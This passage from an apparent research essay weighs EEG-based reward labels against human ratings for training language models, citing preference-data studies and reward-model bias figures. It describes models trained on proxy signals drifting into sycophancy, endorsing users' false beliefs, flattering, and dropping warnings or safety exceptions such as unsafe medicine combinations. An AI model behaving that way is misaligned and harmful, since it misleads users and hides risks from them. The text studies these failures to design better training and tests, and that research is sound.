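Penalizing reading effort should lead a model to write simpler sentences, which is often an improvement. But the model can also make an answer easier to read by leaving out an exception, a calculation or a second interpretation of the question. If a user asks whether two medicines can be taken together, the easiest answer to read may be a plain "yes" that doesn't mention when the combination is unsafe for some people.

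Penalizing arousal would favour bland answers. A model might mention fewer side effects or soften a warning until readers no longer notice it. If the decoder had instead learned to treat striking answers as good, as in the mole example, training would reward dramatic answers.

### A perfect measure of agreement

Even a decoder that measured agreement perfectly would reward a model for telling people what they already think. The resulting behavior, called sycophancy, also occurs in models trained on ordinary ratings.

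How strongly ordinary ratings encourage models to agree with users is less clear than many accounts suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

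| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement involved claims worth agreeing with. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. The preference there was strongest for moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

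Judging by these figures, a perfect agreement label would be worse than the ratings. When two answers differed in how far they endorsed the user's claim, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. If readers kept their opinions while reading, an agreement decoder would rank the more agreeable answer higher nearly every time. It would rank a correction higher only if the correction convinced the reader immediately.

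Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less common on the others.

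They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also labels the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will favour answers that repeat it. The result for Chatbot Arena fits this, though the three collections differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, it weakens one of the best arguments for EEG labels, that they could come from ordinary users reading answers to their own questions.

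Adapting a model to each reader could increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. They did not train the models on that user's reactions, but training on one person's agreement would reward a model even more directly for repeating that person's views.

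Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, the developer must know which beliefs are false, and cannot learn this by measuring the reader's agreement.

### Ratings have biases too

EEG labels can be useful even if they are biased, because the ratings they would replace or supplement are biased too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Structure can make an answer better, so these figures alone don't prove that the raters were wrong.

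Reward models then exaggerated such preferences. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Across these changes, the reward models' preferences correlated at +0.36 with the added feature, while people's correlated at −0.12. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. This is close to the EEG decoder's 38% error rate, although the researchers had designed the pairs to expose biases. Further training on examples that penalized the unwanted features reduced the disagreement to 32.5%.

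People's direct ratings also reflect features they weren't asked to judge. Chen and colleagues compared ratings with text-based measures of seven qualities that participants had been asked about, such as factual accuracy and creativity. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as those measures were. The study is observational, so longer answers may have earned higher ratings because they contained more useful information.

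Other kinds of implicit feedback have had mixed success. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on the content of people's replies to a model's answers, such as requests for clarification. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The result is discouraging for EEG because people can explain in writing what was wrong with an answer, and EEG can't provide that information.

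Combining ratings with EEG scores could help if their biases are opposite. Suppose raters give a padded answer 0.5 points more than an equally good concise one, but its EEG score is 1 point lower because it takes more effort to read. Adding half of the EEG score to the rating would cancel the bias.

The same weight can also do harm. Suppose raters give an answer that corrects a false belief 0.5 points more than one that repeats it, but its EEG score is 1 point lower because the correction is surprising. Adding half of the EEG score then makes the two answers tie. These are the same numbers as in the padding case, so no single weight can remove the preference for padding and keep the preference for the truth. A developer would need different weights for different kinds of answers, and would have to know which kind each answer was.

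A fair test would train one model on ratings, another on EEG labels and a third on both, at the same total cost. The money saved on headsets for the first model should go towards extra ratings, which might improve it just as much as EEG labels would. Researchers could judge the models by checking the facts in each answer and asking users a day later whether it had helped. They should not use immediate ratings or EEG, because either would favour models trained on it. The test should include many questions in which the user is mistaken, because agreement, surprise and correctness are most likely to diverge there.
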